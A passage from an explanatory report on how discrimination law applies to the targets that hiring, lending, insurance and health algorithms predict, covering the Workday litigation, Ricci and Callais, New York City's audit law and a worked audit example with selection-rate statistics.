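None of these rulings depended on what Workday's models were trained to predict. A developer has to decide what counts as a "match", because nobody records a match as an event. It could be a resemblance between an applicant's résumé and the job description, or a recruiter's past decision to interview someone similar. In the second case, recruiters' decisions are the labels, and the model learns any bias in them.

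Workday denies the allegations. It told Reuters that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits like race, age, or disability", according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). This defends the model's inputs but would not answer a complaint that the model uses qualifications to predict a biased outcome.

The disability claim in the June ruling shows how easily these disputes come to involve proxy features. One plaintiff alleges that hiring tools can detect signs of illness, such as medical leave, and screen people out because of them. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that the judge let this claim proceed for procedural reasons. The court has not decided whether the tools do this.

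The court has let people nationwide join the age claim, but that claim may also be a poor way to test a target. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act lets an employer defend a practice as based on a "reasonable factor other than age". In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), the Supreme Court explained that this defense, unlike business necessity, does not require a court to consider whether the employer had a less harmful way to reach its goal. A court could therefore decide the age claim without comparing targets. Mobley's race claim under Title VII would require all three steps.

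### Other AI disputes

Regulators in New York were the first to challenge a proxy target directly. In October 2019, soon after Obermeyer and colleagues published their study, the state's health and financial services departments wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sold the cost-based score. They asked the company to show that the algorithm was not racially discriminatory or stop using it. The letter made no formal finding, so it did not settle whether predicting cost was unlawful. But the regulators already knew what the model predicted and what effect it had, because researchers with access to a hospital's records had published both.

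Massachusetts came close to the same issue in lending. In July 2025, the attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. She alleged that Earnest had not tested its underwriting model for disparate impact, and objected to its use of a proxy feature, the average default rate at an applicant's college. She also alleged that Earnest had trained a model on underwriters' discretionary decisions, which is a complaint about labels. If the intended outcome is repayment, an underwriter's past approval is only a stand-in for it. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether predicting those decisions was justifiable.

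Black and Hispanic rental applicants with housing vouchers sued SafeRent over a score that landlords used to screen tenants. They alleged that the score relied heavily on credit history and ignored that a voucher pays much of the rent. A federal court in Massachusetts allowed part of their case to proceed in 2023, and SafeRent settled for about $2.3 million in 2024 without admitting wrongdoing. It also agreed to stop scoring voucher holders for five years unless an independent body validated the score for use with them.

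The plaintiffs mainly challenged the inputs, but their argument also raises a question about the target. A tenant with old credit card debt may be quite likely to miss a card payment but much less likely to miss rent if the government covers most of it. Validating the score for voucher holders would mean comparing it with how they behaved as tenants, so the settlement calls for something close to an independent measure.

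In the State Farm case, Black homeowners allege that the insurer's automated fraud screening led to more delay and paperwork for their claims than for white homeowners' claims. A federal court in Illinois let one of their Fair Housing Act claims proceed in 2023. That early ruling assumed the allegations were true and did not examine how the company trained its models. The target could matter a great deal because insurers find fraud mostly in the claims they investigate. A model trained on detected fraud could therefore have the same feedback problem as a model trained on child removals.

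Two newer lawsuits could also lead to a dispute about targets. One alleges that Eightfold AI built reports on job applicants without their knowledge and ranked the applicants by their "likelihood of success", according to HR Dive (2026). Some recorded outcome presumably represents success, but the lawsuit is about the undisclosed reports. In the other, employees say that Meta's use of AI in recent layoffs harmed people on protected leave (Starr, *Meta Layoff Suit Serves As Early Test Of AI Bias Claims*). If an employer's model predicted recent output, anyone on leave would score badly for reasons unrelated to ability.

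### Naming the practice

Plaintiffs must trace a disparity to a particular practice, which is hard when they see only the final rejection. Mobley's first complaint failed partly for this reason. The judge found that his own experience was not enough to show a broad disparity, and that it was unclear "what or whose specific use of the tools is allegedly discriminatory", according to Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action* (2024).

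The same judge later accepted a more general description when she certified the age claim, treating Workday's use of its recommendation system to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants" as one unified policy. Workday objected that its tools might affect applicants differently at different employers, for example if a tool trained itself on each employer's workforce. According to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025), the judge did not think this prevented a collective case, because the applicants shared the injury of losing the chance to compete on equal terms.

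This helps plaintiffs, because they can challenge a scoring system before they know what it predicts. But the difficulty Workday raised could return at the second step, because a tool that learns from each customer's employees may have different labels at every company, and a practice must be related to "the position in question". Showing that one employer's labels reflect good performance would do little to show that another's do, much as Albemarle could not extend a good result from one group of jobs to the rest.

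A general challenge could still reveal the target. If the plaintiffs prove a disparity, the defendant has to show that its scores are related to the job, and it can hardly do that without explaining what the scores predict. But a case takes years to reach that stage, and many settle first.

### Suing the vendor

The company that sells a model often chooses the target it is trained to predict, but anti-discrimination law mainly regulates the employer that uses the model. In 2024, Workday argued that the law did not cover it as a software vendor. The court rejected the claim that Workday was an employment agency, because Workday did not find workers for employers. But it held that Workday could still be liable as the employers' agent if they had given it a traditional function of theirs, such as rejecting applicants.

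The judge tested the argument with a hypothetical in which a vendor secretly designs a tool to reject everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers using it don't know. Workday's lawyer accepted that the employers could be sued for intentional discrimination only if they knew. If the vendor could not be liable as their agent, apparently nobody would be. A vendor that chooses a bad target by mistake raises a similar problem. The employer would be responsible for the disparate impact, but might not know what the model predicts or be able to change it.

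The June 2026 ruling went further under California's employment law. The judge allowed claims even from people who applied for jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. She also held that Workday can be liable without proof that its customers broke the law. If other courts agree, a vendor based in California could have to meet the state's standard wherever its customers are.

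### Getting the evidence

A plaintiff who sues a vendor may find that the vendor's customers have the data needed to measure a disparity. This happened to Mobley in May 2026, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. He and the other plaintiffs wanted records of who had applied through Workday and what happened to those applicants. A magistrate judge refused the request because Workday had no legal right to demand the data from its customers. Some of the customers had meanwhile told the plaintiffs to get it from Workday.

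The result depended largely on Workday's contracts, according to CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026). Under these contracts, each customer owns its content, and Workday stores each customer's data separately. The plaintiffs can still subpoena employers, but in a nationwide case that could mean hundreds of requests. The judge did remind the parties that even imperfect statistics have some value as evidence of disparate impact.

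The plaintiffs also asked for Workday's own bias tests. The judge held that attorney-client privilege protected the tests, because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday had said in a published fact sheet that it runs such tests, but the judge ruled that mentioning them outside the lawsuit did not waive the privilege. A company can therefore tell the public that it tests for bias and withhold the results in court. For this reason, Maatman and colleagues, who work for a law firm, advise companies that use AI in hiring to put lawyers in charge of their testing.

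The plaintiffs did obtain Workday's EEO-1 reports. Workday uses its own tools, so the judge thought the reports could show what the company knew about possible disparities. The EEOC is now trying to abolish these reports. Their use is limited anyway, because they describe a company's employees rather than the applicants it rejected and do not record age.

All of this evidence concerns the disparity. To challenge a target, plaintiffs would also need to know what the model was trained to predict, who produced the labels, and how the labels relate to job performance. The May ruling addressed none of these. Under the Guidelines, employers whose tests have an adverse impact are supposed to document much of this information, but the EEOC's second proposal would end that duty. Companies may keep the records anyway, and National Law Review advises them to, because they may need them to defend themselves.

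There have been few lawsuits over AI hiring tools so far. Claims Journal cites experts who think this may be because many applicants don't know an employer has used AI, and because such cases are complicated. Even in *Mobley*, which has gone further than most, the judge said in January 2026 that the evidence indicated the plaintiffs' lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel", according to Law360.

Regulators have come closer than private plaintiffs to examining AI systems' prediction targets. Massachusetts could investigate Earnest before filing a case, and New York could start from a published study of the algorithm. State agencies are now the public bodies most likely to investigate a target with unequal effects.

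## Is it lawful to change a target because of its effect on a group?

Replacing a target because it measures the wrong thing is probably lawful, even if one racial group gains places and another loses them. Choosing a target to change the racial balance is much riskier. An organization that fixes a disparity can therefore face a second lawsuit, from people who did better under the old target and say the change was itself disparate treatment.

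### The case against fixing a disparity

The argument for such a lawsuit has four steps:

1. Treating people worse because of their race is unlawful, even for a good purpose.
2. A neutral decision counts as racial treatment if its purpose is to alter the racial balance.
3. An organization that changes a target after finding a racial disparity has that purpose.
4. The change is therefore unlawful without an exceptional justification.

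The Supreme Court's *Ricci v. DeStefano* decision (2009) supports the first step and shows how demanding the fourth can be. White firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, did better than others on a promotion exam. The city feared a disparate-impact lawsuit, so it threw out the results and promoted nobody. The Court held, five to four, that this was disparate treatment under Title VII. An employer may do this only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" to believe that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. New Haven had strong evidence of a disparity, but it lacked strong evidence that the exam was unrelated to the job or that an equally valid alternative existed. *The War between Disparate Impact and Equal Protection* (2009) points out that the Court relied entirely on Title VII and did not decide what the Constitution allows.

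In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Court held that Harvard and the University of North Carolina had violated the Equal Protection Clause and Title VI by considering applicants' race, according to *The Goose and the Gander*. The majority quoted an old warning that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly", which supports the second step of the argument. But the universities had considered race directly, so the Court did not have to decide whether they could choose race-neutral criteria because of their racial effects. The ruling did not squarely address employment, according to a New York bar association's course description, WBASNY's *The Impact of SFFA on Affirmative Action and DEI Programs* (2024).

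In the third case, *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), Louisiana had drawn a second majority-Black congressional district after a federal judge found that its previous map probably violated the Voting Rights Act. The Supreme Court struck down the new map 6–3. Because the state's "underlying goal was racial", the map had to survive strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and a use of race narrowly tailored to it. The Court had previously accepted only two such interests: preventing serious danger in prisons and remedying specific, identified discrimination that broke the law. The Court added a third, compliance with the Voting Rights Act, but only as the Court now interprets the Act. The general effects of discrimination in society do not qualify. A public hospital therefore could not defend a racial goal by saying that poverty and past discrimination had lowered Black patients' medical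 spending.

*Callais* did not decide whether the same reasoning limits Title VII. The Office of Legal Counsel thinks it does, and describes even neutral actions meant to alter racial balance as intentional discrimination against the group they disadvantage. The Supreme Court has not settled whether an organization intentionally discriminates when it adopts neutral criteria in advance to help an underrepresented group.

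The third step is the weakest, because knowing about an effect is different from wanting it. The Court relied on this distinction in *Callais* itself, where it said that a state may draw districts to help one political party "even if the State were conscious" that the party's most loyal opponents were Black. By the same reasoning, a hospital that adopts a better measure of illness does not have a racial purpose just because it knows the change will enroll more Black patients.

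### Scholars who think the law leaves room

Legal scholars disagreed about how *Ricci* applies to algorithms well before the two later decisions. *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (Bent, 2020) describes the two sides. Barocas and Selbst warned that a law requiring employers to audit their algorithms "may run afoul of Ricci", and Kroll and colleagues saw legal difficulties in correcting a discriminatory algorithm after the fact. Kim replied that *Ricci* does not stop anyone from revising an algorithm after learning that its effects are discriminatory, and MacCarthy agreed with her.

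Kim's reading fits the facts of *Ricci* better. New Haven took an opportunity away from particular people who had already passed the exam. An employer that revises a model for future applicants changes the rules before any of them has a result.

Bent goes beyond Kim's point about revision, arguing that both Title VII and the Constitution leave room for developers to take race into account when they design a fair algorithm. His Title VII argument is still plausible, but his constitutional argument has become harder to sustain. He thought that some uses of race by public bodies to reduce the effects of past discrimination could survive strict scrutiny, but *Callais* allows that only for specific, identified violations. He also recommended pursuing race-conscious goals through formally neutral methods. This is safer than scoring people by race, but the parents in the Montgomery County case say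 their school district used neutral methods in this way.

### Three ways to change a model

The legal risk depends heavily on which of three changes an organization makes. The table applies each change to a hospital that has been predicting health spending to choose patients for extra care. Title VII does not cover a hospital's treatment of patients, but a hospital that takes federal money must obey Title VI, which forbids the same racial classifications as the Equal Protection Clause.

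| Change | Reason for it | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Predict chronic illness instead of spending | Spending overlooks sick patients | Low |
| Choose among equally good targets by how many Black patients each selects | To raise the Black share of patients | Substantial and unsettled |
| Raise Black patients' cost scores | To offset their lower spending | Very high |

**Replacing a target that mismeasures the intended outcome** is the easiest change to defend because the hospital can explain it without mentioning race. When Obermeyer and colleagues changed the target to chronic illness, the patients ranked highest were sicker. The new target should therefore be better for a program meant for the sickest patients, whatever their race. Corrada (2014) makes a similar distinction in employment. His category of "affirmative action" excludes an employer's efforts to make sure that its selection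 criteria apply equally to everyone and do not discriminate.

An opponent could reply that nobody would have looked for the error if it had harmed white patients. The hospital would have a good answer if it could show that it would have changed the target then too. Its case would be weaker if its records covered only the Black share of enrollment and never whether spending was a good measure of illness.

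Evidence of mismeasurement also helps an employer meet the standard in *Ricci*. If the employer can show that its target has little to do with job performance and that predicting the target causes a large disparity, it has a strong basis for expecting to lose a disparate-impact case.

When an organization chooses between two equally valid targets by picking the one with less racial disparity, race decides the outcome because the organization has no other reason to prefer that target. But the third step of the disparate-impact test seems to require this choice, and an employer that knew of such a target could have the strong basis in evidence that New Haven lacked in *Ricci*. A private employer therefore has a reasonable defense under Title VII, although *Ricci* left open whether the part of the statute it would rely on is constitutional. A public agency is in a weaker position because the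 Equal Protection Clause applies to it directly.

*Callais* could also limit how people search for alternatives. It held that a map proposed by plaintiffs "has no value" as evidence if they used race to draw it, because the state could not lawfully have drawn it that way. Plaintiffs can still draw maps without using race and then check the racial effects. If courts extended this rule to models, a plaintiff could train models on different targets and compare the results by race, but could not rely on the search by Watson-Daniels and colleagues for the combination of targets that selected the most Black patients. The best combination they found was almost the same as predicting chronic illness alone, so a hospital could arrive at nearly the same model for either a lawful or a doubtful reason.

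**Adjusting scores by race.** The Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits employers from adjusting scores on "employment related tests", or using different cutoffs, because of race or another trait that Title VII protects. Bent explains that the ban applies even when an employer has a good reason. He imagines a city whose written exam predicts success as a fire captain only for white candidates, and whose field test predicts it only for nonwhite candidates. Weighting the tests differently for each group would make the predictions more accurate, but it would be illegal. Courts have been more lenient about physical tests that set different standards for men and women, and one appeals court accepted a requirement of 30 push-ups for men and 14 for women.

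It is less clear whether a machine-learning model counts as an employment related test. Bent thinks voluntary efforts to make algorithms fairer should survive the 1991 ban. Even if he is right, a model that gives two otherwise identical applicants different scores because of their race would still expose an employer to a disparate-treatment claim. Outside employment, a hospital that raised Black patients' scores would be doing much the same as the universities that lost in 2023.

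The first and third changes can select the same people. In the earlier example, care costs $1,000 per unit of need in group A and $800 in group B. If the hospital multiplies every group B patient's predicted cost by 1.25, it ranks patients by need, just as it would if it predicted need directly. The law treats the two methods differently because only the multiplication depends on the patient's group.

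That distinction also matters in practice because people in the same group differ. Suppose a group A patient lives far from a clinic, so their care costs only $800 per unit of need. With 9 units of need, this patient has a predicted cost of $7,200 and misses the $8,000 cutoff. Adjusting group B's scores does nothing for this patient and gives an undeserved advantage to a group B patient who has good access to care, whereas predicting need treats both patients correctly.

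Developers can also use race only during training, for example by penalizing a model for differences between groups, and leave it out of the finished model so that everyone is scored by the same rule. According to Bent, machine-learning researchers increasingly favor such fairness constraints over withholding race from the algorithm altogether. A constraint's legality probably depends on what it equalizes, because making equally sick patients' scores more alike corrects an error, while forcing equal selection rates pursues racial balance.

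### Before and after the results are in

Timing matters because an employer that discards test results disappoints people who have already passed. In *Ricci*, the Court wrote that fear of a lawsuit "alone cannot justify an employer's reliance on race" when this harms those people (quoted by the law firm Ogletree Deakins, 2009). But the Court also said that Title VII does not stop an employer from considering, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity.

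A developer that compares targets before launch therefore takes the least legal risk. Changing the target of a model already in use is somewhat riskier, but the developer can limit that risk by applying the new target only to future applicants and letting earlier decisions stand. An employer would come closest to New Haven's situation if it scored a group of applicants, saw that most of the top candidates were white, and rescored the same people with a different target before hiring anyone.

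Patients do not study for a risk score as firefighters do for a promotion exam, so they have less reason to expect a hospital to honor it. A hospital could still reduce its legal risk by letting enrolled patients keep their places.

Redesigning early does not protect an organization from every claim. Parents sued Montgomery County's school district even though it changed its rules before the affected students applied.

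### The Montgomery County case

*Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education*, which the Supreme Court agreed to hear on October 19, 2026, concerns four selective magnet middle school programs in Maryland. *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (Roper, Kieser and colleagues, 2026) gives the parents' account. The district used to choose students by grades, teacher recommendations and a cognitive ability test, and by 2013–14 almost half of the students enrolled were Asian American. In 2016, consultants reported large racial and economic disparities in enrollment and recommended changing the criteria. One board member wanted the programs to "be more reflective of our student population".

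The district then began comparing test scores among students at schools with similar poverty levels. It also made admission harder for students who already had many academic peers at their own school. Asian American students were concentrated in a few high-performing schools. At one of the science programs, their share of offers fell from 45.6 percent in the three years before the change to 31.5 percent in the three years after.

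The parents sued in 2020. During the pandemic, the district replaced this process with a lottery for students who scored at or above the 85th percentile for schools like theirs. According to data the parents later obtained, students at the schools with the least poverty needed a math score at the district's 93rd percentile to enter the science lottery, while those at the poorest schools needed a score at the 60th. The district calls its plan "a colorblind lottery", according to ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026).

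The district could defend these rules as a correction for mismeasurement if it showed that test scores understate the ability of students at poorer schools, for example by comparing how students with different scores did in the programs. The parents say the goal was racial balance. No court has held a trial on which account is right, because the trial court dismissed the challenge to the lottery and the Fourth Circuit affirmed in February 2026. Under the Fourth Circuit's rule, the parents had no claim, whatever the district intended, because Asian American students still received a larger share of places than their share of applicants.

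Roper and colleagues say that the First Circuit requires a similar showing but the Second and Third do not. In the Second Circuit's case about New York City's specialized high schools, the number of Asian American students admitted had risen in some years, but the court still allowed a claim that the city had excluded particular students because of their race. When the Supreme Court declined to hear an earlier case, Justice Alito wrote in dissent that the Fourth Circuit's rule lets officials discriminate against any group that continues to outperform others.

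The Supreme Court will decide only whether plaintiffs like these must show that the group they say was targeted suffered "an aggregate disparate impact relative to its share of the applicant pool." It will not apply the three-step test, because the parents allege intentional discrimination. The parents' brief is due on December 10, 2026, and the school board's on January 19, 2027, so a decision is unlikely before spring 2027.

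### What each outcome would mean for targets

If the parents win, the Fourth Circuit will have to consider their evidence of intent for the first time. PRRAC (2026), a civil rights policy group, notes that a lower court could still uphold the district's policy, but it fears that the justices will go beyond the question before them and cast doubt on neutral measures meant to increase diversity. Even a narrow win would expose more public agencies to lawsuits over a change of target, because people who lost places could sue even if their group remained overrepresented. They would still have to prove a racial purpose. Agencies that chose between equally valid targets by their racial effect would be most at risk.

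If the school board wins, public agencies would have more freedom to choose neutral criteria with group effects in mind. Suppose a city then changes the target of its hiring model, and one racial group's share of jobs falls from 60 to 50 percent. If that group makes up 45 percent of applicants, its members could not bring this kind of constitutional claim. They could still sue under Title VII, which has its own rules. But Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* suggests the ruling could affect disparate-impact law in employment too.

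A win for the board would not protect the hospital in the same way. White patients made up about 88 percent of those Obermeyer and colleagues studied, but only about 73 percent of the high-risk group when the model predicted chronic illness. White patients would therefore meet even the Fourth Circuit's requirement, and the hospital would have to defend the change on the ground that spending was a poor measure of who was sick.

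## How would an audit built on the test run?

An audit built on the three-step test would examine what a model predicts (its target) as well as whom it selects, and would set the standard for judging the model before anyone saw the results. Existing protocols each do part of this. The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* examines the target but has no rules about who must prove what. New York State's guidance for insurers follows the legal steps but doesn't single out the target. New York City's hiring audits report only how a tool's results differ between groups.

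### The Playbook and the insurance circular

The Playbook asks an organization to list the algorithms it uses and state what each ought to predict, which is its ideal target. The organization then compares the ideal target with the actual one. If the difference harms a group, the organization fixes or retires the algorithm. A hospital that followed these steps would list "need for care" as the ideal target and "total spending next year" as the actual one, and would have to explain why it used spending instead of need.

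Other health checklists begin similarly. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* first has the user define what a model predicts and how people should use it. *Foundations for fairness in digital health apps* asks whether the recorded outcome is the real target or "a proxy chosen for convenience". The Playbook is voluntary, and an organization can ignore it or follow it and keep the findings private, so it is hard to count how many organizations use it.

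The insurance guidance is closer to the law. In July 2024, New York's Department of Financial Services adopted a circular on insurers' use of AI and outside consumer data in underwriting and pricing, as Gaul and Potesky (2024) describe in *What's In NYDFS Guidance On Use Of AI In Insurance*. Alston & Bird (2024), a law firm, sets out the assessment that insurers must carry out and document:

1. The insurer tests whether its model has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group.
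2. If it does, the insurer looks for a legitimate, lawful and fair explanation. If there is none, it must change the model and start again.
3. If there is an explanation, the insurer must still search for a less discriminatory variable or method that would reasonably meet its business needs.

Consumer Reports called this the first time a state had explicitly told insurers to search for less discriminatory models. Title VII leaves that search to the plaintiff. Predicting a different target could count as a different method under the circular, but an insurer could also complete the third step by dropping a few inputs, without asking whether its model was predicting the right thing.

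The circular is guidance, though Hinshaw, in *NYSDFS Issues Final Circular for Insurers on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), reads it as a signal of the department's enforcement priorities. Insurers have to document their assessments but don't have to publish them, so outsiders can't easily check who has complied.

### What New York City's hiring audits measure

Compliance is easier to study in New York City, where employers have to publish their audit results. Under the city's *Local Law No. 144 of 2021*, which took effect in July 2023, an employer that relies on an automated tool for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test it every year. The auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex and racial group, then divides it by the highest group's rate to get an impact ratio. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) explains that the law sets no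 minimum ratio and that an auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data.

An auditor can do all this without learning what the tool predicts. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes a prediction target that such an audit would not examine. The hiring platform pymetrics had applicants play online games and built a model for each position, using at least 50 of the employer's current workers in that role as positive examples and random profiles from its own database as negative examples. The label records whether someone already has the job, so the model predicts resemblance to the current staff. Resemblance might be a reasonable stand-in for ability if the employer picked its best performers as examples, but if managers had favored one group in past hiring, the model could learn that group's style of play. The researchers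 did not test whether the games predict performance.

Their data also show that combining jobs can hide a disparity. Across about 4.2 million applications, pymetrics recommended 52.5 percent of those from Black applicants and 58.3 percent of those from white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. When the researchers looked at each position separately, they found adverse impact on Black applicants in 82 of the 772 positions with enough data. The city's rules let auditors pool data from different jobs and employers, so a lawful audit could report only the combined ratio.

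For tools that produce scores, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) show in *Local Law 144* that this comparison can miss large differences. Suppose half of each group scores above a median of 50, but the top half of one group all score about 90 and the top half of the other about 60. The impact ratio is 1, yet an employer who interviews only people scoring above 80 will interview nobody from the second group.

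An audit's data can be more flawed than its measure. The law allows auditors to use "test data" when there is too little data from real use, and Gerchick's team found audits that had filled in applicants' scores with a random-number generator. Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

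### How many employers comply

Few employers have published an audit. In a study summarized in Consumer Reports' *New Research*, students searched the websites of 267 employers with open jobs under the city's jurisdiction and found 14 audit reports and 12 of the notices that the law requires. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) stresses that employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law applies to them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule a human decision.

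Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits published up to November 2024, and found audits for only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies. In 53 percent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below four-fifths. Wright's team had found that 96 percent of ratios were above that level. The two samples differ, but the findings are compatible because each audit reports many ratios. If each ratio independently had a 4 percent chance of falling below four-fifths, an audit with 20 ratios would have a 56 percent chance of including at least one below that level.

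In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one problem in its review of 32 companies' audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. When the staff tested the city's complaint line, 75 percent of their calls never reached the department.

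The department fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations but declined to look for violations that nobody had complained about, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Their firm, DCI Consulting, conducts bias audits. The department may have become more active since then. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that a new commissioner has more money and staff and has made algorithmic decisions an early focus.

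Stricter enforcement would produce more impact ratios but no evidence about targets. A New York State bill, A. 3779, goes further by having employers assess a tool's validity every year as well as its disparate impact.

### Who has to prove what

An audit of a target could combine the Playbook's comparison of ideal and actual targets with the burdens of proof in Title VII.

| Step | Who has the burden | Evidence that meets it |
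|---|---|---|
| State the intended outcome | Organization | A dated statement, based on the law or on the organization's earlier public descriptions, that predates any comparison of groups |
| Find an independent measure | Organization | Records that neither the target nor the model's scores influenced, or a new random sample |
| Test the disparity | Auditor | A gap, either overall or among people with equal need, that is large enough to matter and unlikely to be chance |
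| Test the target's validity in each group | Organization | Similar values of the independent measure among people with the same score, whichever group they belong to |
| Compare candidate targets | Organization, for targets in its own records; auditor, for any others | Results for each target on a yardstick chosen in advance |
| Record the reasons | Organization | A file that would let a second auditor repeat the work |

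The audit differs from Title VII mainly in that the organization does most of the searching for alternatives, as New York already requires of insurers. An organization that fails to meet a burden receives an adverse finding, but the audit has no legal force of its own, and a court could reject the finding.

The organization that uses a model may not have built it. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* applies its framework to the cost algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, and divides the work between the health system and the developer. It argues that the health system should have used its claims data before launch to project each group's enrollment relative to clinical need, and that the developer should have worked with the health system, under independent audit, to establish what predicted cost measured and for whom.

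### A worked example: choosing the yardstick

Suppose a health plan has 8,000 members in group A and 2,000 in group B, and its care program has 500 places. The plan gives them to the members it predicts will cost the most. An auditor asks whether the plan should instead predict illness, measured by the number of chronic conditions that will flare up.

| | Cost target | Illness target |
|---|---|---|
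| Places for group A | 440 (5.5%) | 395 (4.9%) |
| Places for group B | 60 (3.0%) | 105 (5.3%) |
| Lower rate divided by higher rate | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| Spending captured | Baseline | 4% less |
| Selected members with an unplanned hospital admission | 31% | 33% |

The cost target is more effective when the auditor measures effectiveness by spending, but the illness target looks slightly more effective when the measure is unplanned admissions. An auditor who chose the measure after seeing this table could therefore choose which target came out ahead. Gerchick and colleagues describe a related danger, "discrimination-hacking", in which auditors pick the data or models that give the most favorable figures.

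The plan therefore has to set its criteria before anyone calculates a rate. Suppose its brochure has always said that the program helps members "whose health puts them at risk of going to the hospital". The plan and the auditor write down that the intended outcome is need for care, that they will measure it by unplanned admissions in the following year, and that an alternative is allowed to do up to 2 percentage points worse. They also record which legal standard of justification the auditor will apply, since a rational connection would be enough under the Justice Department's opinion but not under *Griggs*.

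Unplanned admissions are a reasonable independent measure, since neither model was trained to predict them directly. They add to spending, which gives the model trained to predict cost a small advantage. A larger problem is that the program, if it works, prevents admissions among the people it enrolls, which would make good selections look like mistakes. The auditor avoids this by applying both models to records from the year before the program began.

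### Testing the disparity and the target

To check whether chance could explain a gap in selection rates, the auditor can use the same test as Bommasani and colleagues:

z = (s_A − s_B) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n_A + 1/n_B)],

where s_A and s_B are the selection rates, n_A and n_B are the group sizes and p is the selection rate for everyone. A value above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5 percent level. For the cost target, z is 4.6, and chance would produce such a gap fewer than once in 100,000 tries. For the illness target, the size of z is only 0.6, and group A has the slightly lower rate.

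These figures don't account for need. Suppose 640 members of group A and 240 members of group B had an unplanned admission. The auditor can compare how many of them would have been selected under each target.

| Target | Group A members with an admission | Group B members with an admission | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 131 of 640 (20.5%) | 24 of 240 (10.0%) | 0.49 |
| Illness | 128 of 640 (20.0%) | 37 of 240 (15.4%) | 0.77 |

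The illness target appears to favor group B slightly when the auditor compares overall rates. But among people admitted to the hospital, it selects group B less often, and the ratio of selection rates falls just below four-fifths. Chance would produce a gap that large about one time in eight, so the auditor can't be confident that it is real. The cost target's gap is much too large to attribute to chance. Admission is a crude sign of equal need, and with more data the auditor could compare people with the same number of admissions.

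The opposite conclusion is also possible. Suppose each target selected the same people as before, but only 120 members of group B had an admission. The cost target would have selected 20.0 percent of those 120, almost the same rate as in group A, despite its overall ratio of 0.55. Among people with an admission, the illness target would have selected 30.8 percent in group B and 20.0 percent in group A, a ratio of 0.65 that disadvantages group A.

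An auditor should require a justification if either kind of gap appears. An auditor who relied only on overall rates would have missed the harm done by the hospital algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. If an overall gap is misleading, the organization can show that need differs between the groups.

With 240 admissions in group B, the health plan can't do that. Among the members it selected using its cost target, 30 percent of those in group A and 40 percent of those in group B had an unplanned admission. Only 60 of the selected members were in group B, so chance could explain the difference. The auditor therefore looks at everyone in the top fifth of predicted cost, where 18 percent of the 1,700 people in group A and 27 percent of the 300 in group B had an unplanned admission. Chance would produce a difference this large about three times in 10,000. Cost understates need in group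 B, and the plan has failed to justify its target.

In the top fifth of predicted illness, the shares are 19 percent in group A and 21 percent in group B, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Comparing the two targets

The two targets select many of the same people, so the auditor should concentrate on those only one target selects. Suppose each target selects 500 members, and 350 are on both lists. Of the 150 members selected only by the illness target, 50 had an unplanned admission, compared with 40 of the 150 selected only by the cost target. Across each full list of 500, the admission rate is 2 percentage points higher for the illness target, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −1 to 5.

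That isn't enough to show that predicting illness is better. But the plan allowed in advance for a loss of up to 2 points, and a loss that large is unlikely. Among members who had an admission, predicting illness also narrows the gap from 10.5 points to 4.6. It therefore qualifies as a less discriminatory alternative.

If the program's stated purpose had been to manage the plan's most expensive members, the audit would have judged the model against spending, and the cost target would probably have passed. A calibrated cost model would be valid by that standard. Among members with the same actual costs, there would probably be little gap between groups for another target to reduce.

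An auditor who used spending as the measure but compared overall selection rates would reach a less certain result. The illness target would reduce the disparity but capture 4 percent less spending. The illness target would fail if the law required an equally effective alternative, but might pass if the law required only a comparable one.

### Recording the reasons

The plan should then record why it is changing its target. The strongest reason, and the safest one if someone sues over the change, is that members of group B were sicker than members of group A with the same predicted cost. The record should also include the original statement of purpose, the definitions of the labels, the code, and the results for every target the plan considered.

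A second auditor could use the file to check the first one's judgment. When researchers piloted the checklist for hospital readmission models, one person assessed each model, at least two others verified the answers, and the team settled disagreements by reviewing the evidence together. An audit of a target needs the same kind of review where people are most likely to disagree, such as on what the program is for and how large a loss is acceptable.

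The audit also has to continue after launch. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* points out that offering places fairly does not guarantee fair enrollment, because enrollment also depends on trust, language and whether staff can reach people. The health plan should therefore keep reporting how the people who enroll compare with those who need care.

### When the groups are small

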